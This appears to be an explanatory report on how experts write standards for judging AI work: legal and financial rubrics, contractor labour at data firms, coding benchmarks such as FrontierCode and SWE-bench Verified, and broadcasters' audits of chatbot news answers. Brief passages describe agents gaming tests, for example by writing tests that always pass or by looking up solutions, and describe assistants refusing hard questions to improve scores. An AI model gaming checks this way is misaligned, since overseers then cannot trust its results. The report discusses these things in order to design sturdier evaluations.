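A second expert reviewed and edited each task, and an automated check looked for criteria that broke the writing rules. Finally, experts who had not written the task marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree" based on whether it was accurate, relevant and well constructed. They agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

This is reassuring about errors in the criteria, but not about gaps. A reviewer can accept every criterion on a reasonable list without noticing that an important one is missing. To find gaps, Scale AI could have asked a second expert to write criteria for the same question without seeing the first list, then compared the two.

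Experts also agree more easily on whether a criterion is fair than on whether an answer meets it. On 101 tasks, two experts independently applied the criteria to answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their kappa was 0.589, a little higher than the figure for Japanese physicians and just under McHugh's minimum of 0.60. Two automated judges, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts about as closely as the experts agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.603 and 0.605. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.535. Scale AI chose o4-mini because it was cheaper to run.

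Written criteria let evaluators see where a model was weak. The best overall scores in 2025 were about 0.5 in both fields, but an overall score is of little use to a tax adviser. When Scale AI grouped the criteria by the skill they required, GPT-5 scored 0.64 on international corporate tax law and Grok 4 scored 0.16. Those models are out of date too, but a firm can apply the same 19,356 criteria to a new model without hiring the experts again.

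### Criteria extracted from a model answer

Writing up to 30 criteria for every question takes a lot of expert time. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) describes DeCE, a method from work at Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information to law firms. An expert provides a model answer, and a language model extracts the criteria from it. DeCE then scores the AI's answer separately for precision (whether its content is accurate and relevant) and recall (whether it covers what the expert's answer required).

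Suppose an expert's answer on an unfair dismissal claim contains eight necessary points. A chatbot makes five statements, all correct and relevant, but covers only four of those points, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%. A longer answer might cover all eight points but add three invented cases. Giving each answer a single mark of 6 out of 10 would not show that a lawyer needs to add to the first and check the second. In tests on real legal questions from several jurisdictions, general-purpose models tended to have better recall and specialised models better precision.

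DeCE's scores correlated with legal experts' judgements at 0.78, compared with 0.35 for a single overall score from a language model and 0.12 for traditional metrics. Experts revised only 11.95% of the extracted criteria.

DeCE probably depends heavily on the expert's answer. *RubricBench* (2026) compared automated judges that wrote their own criteria from the request alone with judges that received human-written ones. The judges did worse with their own criteria, and more computation did not close the gap. DeCE's language model has an easier task because a legal expert has already decided what belongs in the answer.

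But DeCE's criteria also omit anything that person left out. If there are two sound ways to argue a case and the expert used one, a chatbot that argues the other may lose marks for recall. Like PRBench's 93.9%, the low revision rate is weak evidence that the criteria are complete, since reviewers can correct the criteria on a list without noticing that others are missing. A firm could reduce the risk by having two lawyers write model answers and treating points that appear in only one as optional.

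Thomson Reuters has since trained its own model for legal, tax and journalistic work. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) report in *Thomson* that the company directed its experts towards subjects that its existing training data covered thinly. Experts' time is expensive, so this seems a sensible way to use it, however they record their judgement.

### Lawyers try both methods

GDPval and PRBench used different experts and tasks, so their results can't show whether expert comparisons or written criteria work better. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on the same 30 legal tasks with the same pool of 51 lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience. The tasks and rubrics came from Harvey, a legal AI company.

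The researchers needed answers whose quality they knew in advance, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write excellent, good and intermediate versions, telling it how much depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance each should show. For each task, a lawyer either scored three versions with Harvey's rubric or compared them in pairs.

| | Comparisons | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that favoured the better version | 66.9% | 54.2% |
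| Correlation of pooled rankings with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The correlations differ much more than the percentages because they combine many lawyers' judgements on each task. If each lawyer is right two times out of three, the majority will usually be right, but combining a modest number of lawyers doesn't help much if each is right only slightly more often than chance.

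Some of the advantage came from length, since the better versions were usually longer. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers reversed which version was longer and estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance. If that share applied to all the comparisons, lawyers would have favoured the better version about 56% of the time without the effect of length, close to the rubric's result. A preference for length is sometimes justified, because a memo that deals with more exceptions has to be longer. Still, less than two minutes is a short time to compare two pieces of legal work, and some lawyers may have picked the one that looked more substantial.

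The rubrics may also have measured different qualities from the ones the researchers varied, such as nuance and willingness to take a position. Harvey's lawyers had written the criteria for particular tasks. About three-quarters of the time, a better and a worse version got the same points on a criterion. A rubric can't separate two memos if both contain every point on its list and one is better argued. Different rubrics might have separated the versions, and Yang and colleagues released the data so that others can try them.

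Negative criteria caused a separate problem for one automated judge, GPT-5.4. It gave better answers more points but also deducted more from them, and its rankings improved substantially when the researchers ignored the deductions. Ignoring them made little difference with human scorers. A company that uses negative weights, as PRBench does, should therefore check whether its judge deducts more from thorough answers because they contain more to criticise.

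### What each method loses

A ranking does not record why experts preferred one piece of work to another. GDPval asked its experts for comments, which supplied many of the reasons, but it still needed a second group of experts to find out which losses were serious. Rankings are also hard to reuse. When a developer releases a new model, OpenAI must pay for another 2,000 hours of comparisons or rely on its weaker automated grader.

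Written criteria leave out whatever their writers didn't think of or couldn't put into words. Adding more criteria helps only with qualities that someone has noticed, and it can reward answers that cover every point without reaching a conclusion, which would be poor advice for a client.

Comparisons are therefore a sensible way to test a rubric. Suppose a bank has a rubric for credit memos, and its analysts compare 100 pairs of memos without seeing the scores. In 20 pairs they prefer the memo with the lower score, and the bank can ask them why. The rubric may lack a criterion for reaching a clear recommendation, in which case the bank adds one, much as product teams revise their rubrics during review. But if the analysts just preferred the longer memo, the bank should leave the rubric alone. This takes far less work than using comparisons as a permanent release check, because the bank needs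 only enough of them to find the gaps.

### The people who write the criteria

AI developers buy much of this work from firms such as Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of roughly $130 each. Rates vary widely. Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an interview with Mercor's chief executive, gives a rate of $150 an hour for poets. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) puts the top rate in the market at $1,000 an hour.

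For *You Could Be Next*, a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 people who do such work. On one Mercor project, hundreds of contractors each wrote a request that someone might make of a chatbot, an ideal response and a detailed checklist defining that response. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. On other projects, people grade the checklists or apply them to chatbots' answers. Some projects call only for requests that the client's current model fails to answer well, which contractors call "stumpers". On others, teams of lawyers or consultants spend days inventing a fictional company's emails and financial forecasts, which colleagues then use as the setting for tasks.

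Contractors usually don't know whose model they are training or what it is for. Managers refer only to "the client", and contractors who discover the client's name are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. Developers have commercial reasons for this secrecy, but it makes quality standards harder to write. A lawyer writing criteria for an answer about eviction, for example, would want the answer for a frightened tenant to differ from the one for a housing solicitor. PRBench avoided this problem by recording whether each question came from an expert or a layperson.

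The work is also insecure. Mercor paused the first project of a former journalist, whom Dzieza calls Katya, two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. A later project paid her $8 an hour less for almost the same work, and she also had to defeat the model in the same amount of time. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project on which about 5,000 people had tagged videos for Meta, and offered workers the same job under a new name for $16 an hour instead of $21. In *Short Changed*, Wilkins also reports on thousands of contracts that ended before work resumed at much lower rates.

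Software on contractors' computers records their working time to the second, and Mercor can deduct time that the software classes as unproductive. Data companies say they need the software to count hours accurately and stop people from using AI. One writer told Dzieza that he turned it off while reading instructions, and worked unpaid when a task ran over its target, because he was afraid of losing the job. If many people do this, the company's records will understate how long good criteria take to write, and managers may set the next target even lower.

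### What the pressure does to quality

Contractors' use of AI is the clearest warning sign. A retail expert told Dzieza that her time target for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She began asking chatbots to write requests that they would fail to handle, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) found that data companies had dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI to do their training work. One contractor said people used AI "all the time". Reviewers are instructed not to use AI-detection software, on the grounds that it is unreliable, so they look for repetitive wording or suspiciously fast work. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

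If models write worse criteria than people do, as *RubricBench* suggests, a client that pays for a lawyer's checklist and receives a chatbot's does not get what it paid for. The problem may be hard to detect, because the criteria will be fluent and relevant, and another lawyer may well agree with most of them.

Carelessness in comparisons is easier to detect. A contractor who had trained models for several AI companies told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. A company that gives the same items to several people should notice that such a contractor agrees with the others less often than they agree with one another.

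These accounts come from a small number of anonymous workers, some of whom had lost their jobs, and Mercor also employs many people who presumably do careful work for good pay. The accounts don't show how much bad data reaches developers, but a developer could find out fairly cheaply. It could order criteria for the same 50 questions from contractors with tight targets and from contractors with no time limit, then see which set better predicts independent experts' rankings.

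### Work that no public test covers

Experts have so far defined standards for only part of office work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched the tasks in 29 AI tests to the US government's list of 923 occupations and 18,797 occupational tasks. Mercor counted an occupational task as covered if at least five test questions involved it. The tests covered 924 tasks, about 5% of the total, and only 208 occupations had at least one covered task.

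Tests covered a larger share of occupations in business and finance (33 of 48) and law (5 of 7) than in office and administrative work (21 of 51). The legal figure overstates coverage, because the tests concentrate on lawyers and include little of the work of legal secretaries and court clerks, which AI could affect just as much. The pattern may reflect total wages, since tests were more likely to cover occupations with a larger wage bill. GDPval chose its occupations partly by that measure.

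Mercor sells the expert work that would fill these gaps and says it hopes to "help fill" them, so it benefits if they look large. It does state most of the map's limits. Any short list of tests will understate coverage, and Mercor left out tests that models had already mastered and tests that require only answers or advice. The second exclusion would seem to rule out PRBench. It probably also helps explain why the map shows only 12 of 89 healthcare occupations as covered, even though physicians wrote tens of thousands of criteria for HealthBench.

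The map counts only public tests, apart from Mercor's own. Data companies advertise for chefs, archivists, police sergeants and rental-counter clerks, so developers may already have private criteria for many occupations where the map shows no tests. A law firm that wants a model to do its secretaries' work can't inspect those criteria or ask who wrote them, so it will have to ask its own secretaries what a properly prepared court filing looks like.

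## Maintainers' standards for AI-written code

Unlike a court filing, code can be run to see whether it works. Developers write tests, small programs that call the code and compare the result with the correct one. AI developers widely used SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, to measure how well their models write code. It contains 500 problems from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. A model gets a description of a problem and the code as it was before someone fixed it. Its solution passes if hidden tests show that it fixes the problem without breaking anything else.

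Code must do more than pass tests to be accepted into a real project. The project's maintainers, the developers in charge, read each proposed change (a pull request, or PR) and decide whether to merge it into the main version of the code. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had four maintainers review 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. After allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR found that they would have refused about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the refused changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

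The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to a maintainer's comments. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what models can do. But the result means that a pass on SWE-bench Verified was poor evidence that a project would accept the work.

### How maintainers' judgement became a rubric

In June 2026 Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published FrontierCode, a test of whether a maintainer would merge a model's work. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks, which more than 20 open-source developers wrote for projects they maintain. Each task took its author over 40 hours. An experienced maintainer can often tell quickly that a change is wrong for the project, but it takes much longer to write down why in a form that a computer can check.

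The agent receives a short description of the task and the project's general rules on testing and style. It has to work out the rest from the existing code, as a new human contributor would. FrontierCode then covers six qualities:

| Quality | What it means | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | The change solves the problem | Run hidden tests, adapted to the agent's solution if necessary |
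| Regression safety | Nothing that worked before has broken | Run a shell command, which must finish without an error |
| Mechanical cleanliness | The code builds and passes the project's automatic style checks | Run a shell command, as above |
| Test correctness | The agent's own tests detect the problem | Run those tests on the original code, where they must fail |
| Scope | The change touches only what it needs to | Limit the files and the number of lines that may change |
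| Code quality | The code is readable and follows the project's conventions | Have a language model review the change against written instructions |

Developers who fix a bug normally add a test so that they will notice if the bug comes back. The check on the agent's own tests instead runs them on the old code, where they must fail. Otherwise, an agent could satisfy a rule requiring a test by adding one that always passes. The check is less useful for new features, since a test that calls a function the agent has just added will fail on the old code simply because the function isn't there.

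Adapted tests allow for correct solutions that use different function names or error messages. A Cognition tool called mutagent uses a language model to edit the tests, or sometimes the program, to fit the agent's choices, and the tests then run as normal.

### Blocking criteria and the score

The maintainer classes each criterion as blocking if failing it would be a reason to refuse the change. Blocking criteria include correctness and can also cover speed or scope. Readability and similar qualities are usually non-blocking. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and any other change receives the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

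Suppose a calendar program has a bug that moves weekly meetings by an hour when the clocks change. A maintainer might write this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | Blocking? |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings keep their local time when the clocks change | 4 | Yes |
| All existing tests still pass | 2 | Yes |
| Only the code for repeating events changes | 1 | Yes |
| The agent's new test fails on the old code | 1 | No |
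| The fix uses the project's existing time-zone function | 1 | No |
| The code is easy to read | 1 | No |

Agent A fixes the bug elegantly and writes a good test, but it also tidies the date formatting in eleven files that have nothing to do with repeating events. It scores zero because of those extra changes, even though it met criteria worth 9 of the 10 points. Agent B fixes the bug with a clumsy copy of the time-zone function, and its test would have passed on the old code. It meets only the three blocking criteria and scores 0.7.

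The maintainer would have to check eleven files that nobody had asked agent A to change, any of which might now contain a new bug.

Counting failures as zero makes average scores harder to interpret. A model with an average of 45% might meet the blocking criteria on half of the tasks and earn 90% of the points on those, or meet them on three-quarters and earn 60%. Cognition therefore also reports a pass rate, the share of attempts that meet every blocking criterion. The pass rate is more useful than the average score to a team that wants to know how often it will have to reject an agent's work.

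### Two warnings that look the same

One of the tasks comes from jsonschema, a project written in C++. The agent has to create a function called LOG_WARNING, which prints warnings to standard error (the channel that programs use for messages about problems), and use it for every warning in the project. Some warnings are several lines long. In simplified form, the maintainer wants the code to look like this:

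```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n"
              << "Use it only for old files.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it only for old files.\n";
```

Both versions show the user the same warning, so a test that compares the printed text can't distinguish them. But the second version works only while LOG_WARNING prints to standard error. If someone later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the first line of each warning will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen. The model's version therefore fails a blocking criterion and scores zero.

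The criterion seems fair, because the task description asked for the new function wherever the program prints a warning. It is less clear that failing it deserves a zero. A maintainer reviewing this change could point out the stray lines, and the agent could correct them in a minute. FrontierCode doesn't give the agent that feedback, so the change scores the same as one that doesn't work at all.

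### Trying to break the rubric

Cognition requires each task's author to complete several steps before the task can enter the test. The first is to write down the reason for each item in the rubric. Reviewers can then challenge those reasons, and writing them down may expose criteria that are only habits.

The author then tries to get a passing score with bad work, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. In the calendar example, the author might subtract an hour from every meeting between March and October. This could pass if all the hidden tests use London dates, but it would be wrong in Sydney, where the clocks go forward in October, so the author would add a test with Sydney dates. Cognition also has Devin look for ways to cheat. These attempts can reveal missing criteria, which PRBench's reviewers could easily overlook.

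For the opposite check, the author writes a valid solution that differs from the official one. If that solution fails, the rubric is too rigid. A rubric that passed only the first check could be so strict that it rejected nearly everything.

The author also writes four solutions meant to earn different scores between 0 and 100%. If two solutions of clearly different quality get the same score, the criteria or weights need to change. This check would have been useful for the legal rubrics in JudgmentBench, under which better and worse memos often got the same points. But because one person writes both the rubric and the solutions, the check can only show that the scores match that person's idea of quality.

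Finally, an experienced contributor who leads a small group of authors reviews the task, usually over several rounds, and then a Cognition researcher reviews it with the author and the group leader. Researchers also try to solve a random subset of tasks themselves to check whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair. Reviewers can send a task back at any stage, and most tasks go back more than once.

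Lu and colleagues describe their claimed 81% improvement over earlier tests in two ways. They say that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. A false positive is a wrong solution that passes. They also say that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading tests. Those errors would also include correct solutions that fail. The distinction matters because very strict criteria can reduce false positives while causing more correct solutions to fail.

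The 81% figure comes from an analysis of agents' trajectories, the step-by-step records of their attempts. Lu and colleagues don't say how many trajectories they analysed or who decided which solutions were correct. The figure is also relative to SWE-Bench Pro's error rate, so if SWE-Bench Pro wrongly passed 20 of every 100 bad solutions, an 81% reduction would leave about 4. SWE-Bench Pro is a weak baseline, since about 30% of its tasks are broken according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The steps Cognition describes give good reason to expect fewer errors, but the 81% is hard to rely on without more detail.

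### Scores from June to October 2026

Cognition ran each model five times at each reasoning-effort setting and reported the average for the best setting. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 4.7%. On all 150 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8%. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

Another test suggests that counting code quality can change which model ranks first. Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel AI, has a "basic" solve rate and a "tasteful" one, which also reflects design preferences and an automated judge's view of the code. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports that GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 56.8% to 39.8% on the basic rate, but Opus led by 25.0% to 15.9% on the tasteful rate. Comparing earlier models, METR's human maintainers had similarly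 noticed that GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality. A company that will maintain its code for ten years might therefore choose a different model from someone who needs a script to work once.

On 27 October Cognition released *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version with tasks from 55% more projects, including security fixes and performance improvements. Tasks have 43% more blocking criteria than in version 1.1, and the reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. The new criteria put more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the description mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a sister function, the agent should fix both.

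These are some of the results, with each model at its best setting:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Version 1.1 had become less useful for choosing between these models because only about ten points separated the first from the last. In version 2.0 the gap is nearly 28 points.

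In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition's reviewers often found edge cases that the merged code missed, and in one project an agent found a security hole. The written standard is therefore stricter in places than the one the projects applied to their own contributors. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score when version 2.0 came out, at 45.5%, but maintainers wouldn't necessarily reject more than half of its work.

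### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier collection, and kept 500. By early 2026 the best models scored about 80%, and progress had slowed. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models' limitations or from flaws in the problems.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI chose these problems because models struggled with them, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, about 82 problems were flawed, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The best score was 80.9%, so flawed problems could account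 for much of the remaining 19.1%.

Some tests were too narrow, rejecting correct solutions that differed in irrelevant details. For a problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests required a function called get_annotation. The description never mentioned that name, so a model that fixed the problem with a differently named function would fail. Other tests checked for fixes that the description didn't ask for. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy described one fault, but the tests also covered two others that the original developer had fixed at the same time.

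The second cause was contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems or their solutions in training. The projects are public, and AI developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required an option called edit_only that the description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced this option.

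To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google across 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID.

Contamination, where a model's training data includes benchmark problems, makes bad tests worse. A model that wasn't trained on the pylint problem may write a good fix and fail, while one that has memorised the function's name will pass. A higher score may then show only that more of the answers were in a model's training data. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

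OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after another audit. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's agent-assisted review found that 27.4% of the tasks were broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1%. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% would have come from broken tasks.

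Both sets used tests that developers had written to check one particular change, not every possible solution. Reviewers could remove the worst cases, but even with three engineers per problem, they missed dozens. FrontierCode requires producing an alternative solution and checking whether it passes, which should reveal a narrow test much more reliably than reading the test would.

Thoroughness criteria could bring back overly broad tests, since both cover work that the description doesn't mention. The criteria differ from such tests only if a competent contributor could infer the requirement from the code. Someone fixing a bug can reasonably check for it in a related function, but nobody could have guessed the two extra SymPy faults from the description. Thoroughness can also conflict with scope, since a maintainer might see a second fix as either diligence or interference. The task's author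 has to decide which before any agent attempts the task.

### Objections to FrontierCode

Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in tests that make its own models look good. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (September 2026) opens with SWE-2's score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, less than a point behind Claude Fable 5.1, which cost far more to run. On Terminal-Bench 4, a test from outside the company, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a result Cognition included in its table but not in its headline.

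The October results count somewhat against the suspicion that Cognition had trained SWE-2 to do well on the company's own test. SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among the eight models in Cognition's comparison, and the company published the result. SWE-2 also kept its lead over Kimi K3, the model Cognition had trained further to build it. The lead was 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 points on version 2.0. If the extra training had mainly taught SWE-2 the old tasks, most of that lead should have disappeared. However, both versions use Cognition's methods, so the results don't rule out a bias that they share.

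The matter would be easier to settle if outsiders could read the tasks. Cognition has no current plans to release them because it wants to avoid contamination, although it lets other developers have their models evaluated. SWE-bench Verified shows why secrecy is reasonable, and OpenAI also recommends privately written tests. But the public then has to trust Cognition's scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* doesn't provide independent confirmation, because it takes its figures from Cognition's leaderboard. Cognition could publish retired tasks, which would let others check the criteria without contaminating the current test.

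Keeping the tasks private also protects them only partly, because the projects are public. In 20% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution is the same as the public one, which a model may have seen in training. Agents with internet access could also look solutions up. Since version 1.1, Cognition has given zero to attempts it flags for doing so.

A more basic problem is that very few people decide what counts as mergeable. One maintainer writes the criteria for a task, and the reviewers may not know the project as well. METR's study suggests that another maintainer might have set a different standard. Its maintainers reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged and accepted only 68% of them. With so few changes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and the maintainers lacked the automated checks they normally have. On average, they judged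 the changes to be 90% of the way to acceptable, so they seem to have objected mostly to final details. Many of FrontierCode's distinctive criteria, such as the one for multi-line warnings, concern such details.

Writing the criteria down ensures that every model faces the same standard, but a second maintainer might still disagree with it. Lu and colleagues don't report how much maintainers agree. Cognition could measure this by asking a second maintainer of each project to mark the criteria as blocking or non-blocking without seeing the first maintainer's choices. It could also follow METR and have maintainers review a mix of passing and failing changes without knowing the scores.

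The last objection is to the criteria that a language model judges. Lu and colleagues prefer ordinary tests wherever a program can settle the question, and use models for qualities such as readability. If a model wrongly fails a good solution on a non-blocking criterion, the solution loses a few points, but on a blocking criterion its score drops to zero. The risk of a wrongful zero grows with the number of blocking criteria that a model judges. If a task has five such criteria, and the model wrongly fails 3% of good solutions on each, about 14% of good solutions will score zero, assuming the errors are independent. With seven such criteria, an increase close to the one in version 2.0, the figure would be 19%. A software team using a similar rubric could have a developer read every change that failed only because a model judged that it didn't meet a blocking criterion.

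## Public broadcasters' tests of AI answers about the news

Unlike a software maintainer, who can refuse to merge an AI-written change, a news editor cannot block a chatbot's answer that misquotes her reporters. Another company runs the chatbot, and its users may never visit her website. Journalists at the BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, responded by assessing chatbots' answers themselves and publishing the results.

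For *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*, published in February 2025, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news. The questions came from popular Google searches, and each prompt asked the assistant to use BBC News sources where possible. Forty-five journalists rated 362 answers on seven criteria, including accuracy, impartiality and how well the answer represented BBC reporting. They found significant issues in 51% of answers. For example, Gemini wrote that the NHS recommends methods other than vaping to smokers who want to quit, when the NHS does recommend vaping for this.

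### Twenty-two broadcasters and thirty questions

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, then joined the BBC to find out whether other newsrooms had the same problem. Their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster asked the same four assistants the same 30 questions, including "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each prompt included a request to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. Some broadcasters added questions about local stories, but the main results cover only the shared questions.

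The broadcasters tested the free versions on their default settings, because most people probably use those. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Copilot and Perplexity offered no choice of model. In all, 271 journalists took part, and they rated 2,709 answers to the shared questions on five criteria:

| Criterion | What the journalists checked | An answer that fell short |
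|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Facts are right and quotations match the source | Perplexity quoted a union leader on "drastic pay reductions", but she had said "savage pay cuts" |
| Sourcing | The cited sources support the claims | Gemini credited claims about the Los Angeles fires to Canada's CBC News without linking to any CBC page |
| Opinion and fact | Readers can tell what is opinion and whose it is | Copilot turned a politician's praise of NATO into a statement of fact |
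| Editorialising | The answer adds no judgement that readers might attribute to the broadcaster | ChatGPT called Trump's tariff methods "simplistic" and cited Belgium's RTBF, which had not used the word |
| Context | A non-expert gets the facts and viewpoints needed to understand the answer | ChatGPT said climate change had intensified 25 of 219 weather disasters, but researchers had studied only 29 of them in detail |

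For each criterion, journalists chose between no issues, some issues, significant issues and "don't know". An issue was significant if it materially affected that aspect of the answer. For accuracy, this meant an error that "could materially mislead the reader".

Journalists sometimes judged an error to be material when an ordinary reader would consider it a detail. The BBC asked ChatGPT about Peter Sullivan, whose murder conviction a court had quashed after he had spent more than 38 years in prison. ChatGPT answered that the police had reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but the BBC article it cited said they had started reinvestigating while the appeal was under way. ChatGPT's version suggests that the police did nothing until the court had cleared him. The reviewer called the answer materially inaccurate and unfair to the police, and said it would lead to an editorial complaint.

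### What the 45% contains

Journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. The published counts give these rates of significant issues:

| | All | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 45% | 37% | 36% | 30% | 76% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% |
| Facts | 17% | 18% | 20% | 16% | 14% |
| Quotations (answers containing any) | 12% | 4% | 11% | 11% | 20% |
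| Context | 14% | 23% | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| Opinion and fact | 6% | 6% | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| Editorialising (answers using the broadcaster's material) | 6% | 3% | 4% | 7% | 11% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the fewest significant factual errors. It did badly because of its sourcing. The scoring rules counted any answer without a direct link as having a significant sourcing issue, and 42% of Gemini's answers lacked one. An answer that correctly said Türkiye was not in the EU, but gave no link, would count towards the overall rate of 45%. Without Gemini, that rate would have been about 34%.

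The headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), said that assistants do this "45% of the time". The ratings don't support such a strong claim, since an answer can lack a link without misrepresenting anything. The share of answers with significant errors in facts or quotations, which is still high at 20%, is a better guide to how often the assistants got the news seriously wrong.

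The prompts may also have caused some of the failures. In 54% of Gemini's answers, reviewers noted a wrong or uncheckable claim about sources, typically a phrase such as "according to Radio France" with no link to Radio France. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have been responding to the instruction in the prompts to use a particular broadcaster's reporting. Few ordinary users would include that instruction.

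In another respect, the test was easier than everyday use. Many of the broadcasters normally block assistants from reading their websites but lifted the blocks while collecting the answers. Someone asking the same question a month later might have received an answer based on poorer sources.

### From criteria to a list of failures

Alongside the study, the EBU and BBC published their *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), mainly for technology companies, newsrooms and researchers. It describes a good answer as one that is accurate, provides the necessary context, separates opinion from fact and has clear, appropriate sources. It also lists 38 ways an answer can fail, 14 of which concern sourcing, and illustrates them with answers from the study.

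The list can help engineers decide what to fix in news answers, roughly as MQM's error categories do for translation. If most of an assistant's errors are out-of-date facts, engineers should probably look at how it chooses articles. If most are altered quotations, they could have a program compare each quotation with the cited page.

Unlike MQM, the toolkit has no penalty points. It also sets no blocking criteria or pass mark, and the EBU and BBC leave open what level of performance would be "good enough". A developer would also have to balance some failures against each other. The toolkit counts both refusing legitimate news questions and sounding too confident as failures, and reducing one may increase the other. The study's main results don't capture this trade-off because they leave out refusals. This made little difference in 2025, when assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions,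 but a company could improve its score in a future round by making its assistant refuse difficult ones.

News answers also go out of date faster than most medical or legal ones. Pope Francis died in April 2025, and several assistants still named him as Pope in late May. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Reviewers had to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant wrote it, and anyone building a trusted evaluation set from these questions would have to keep updating the correct answers.

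Journalists reported that a single answer could take several hours to check. The EBU and BBC accept that their method needs more development before it can become a regular, large-scale benchmark. An automated judge would be faster, but someone would first have to compare its ratings with those of journalists.

### Journalists as judges of their own work

In the BBC's first test, reviewers had often written the articles that the assistants cited. Such reviewers are well placed to notice altered quotations, but they may also judge them more harshly. Both studies removed the assistants' names, and the BBC also randomised the order of the answers. Some reviewers could probably still guess which assistant they were reading, because Copilot tended to write short answers and Perplexity sometimes added long lists of irrelevant links.

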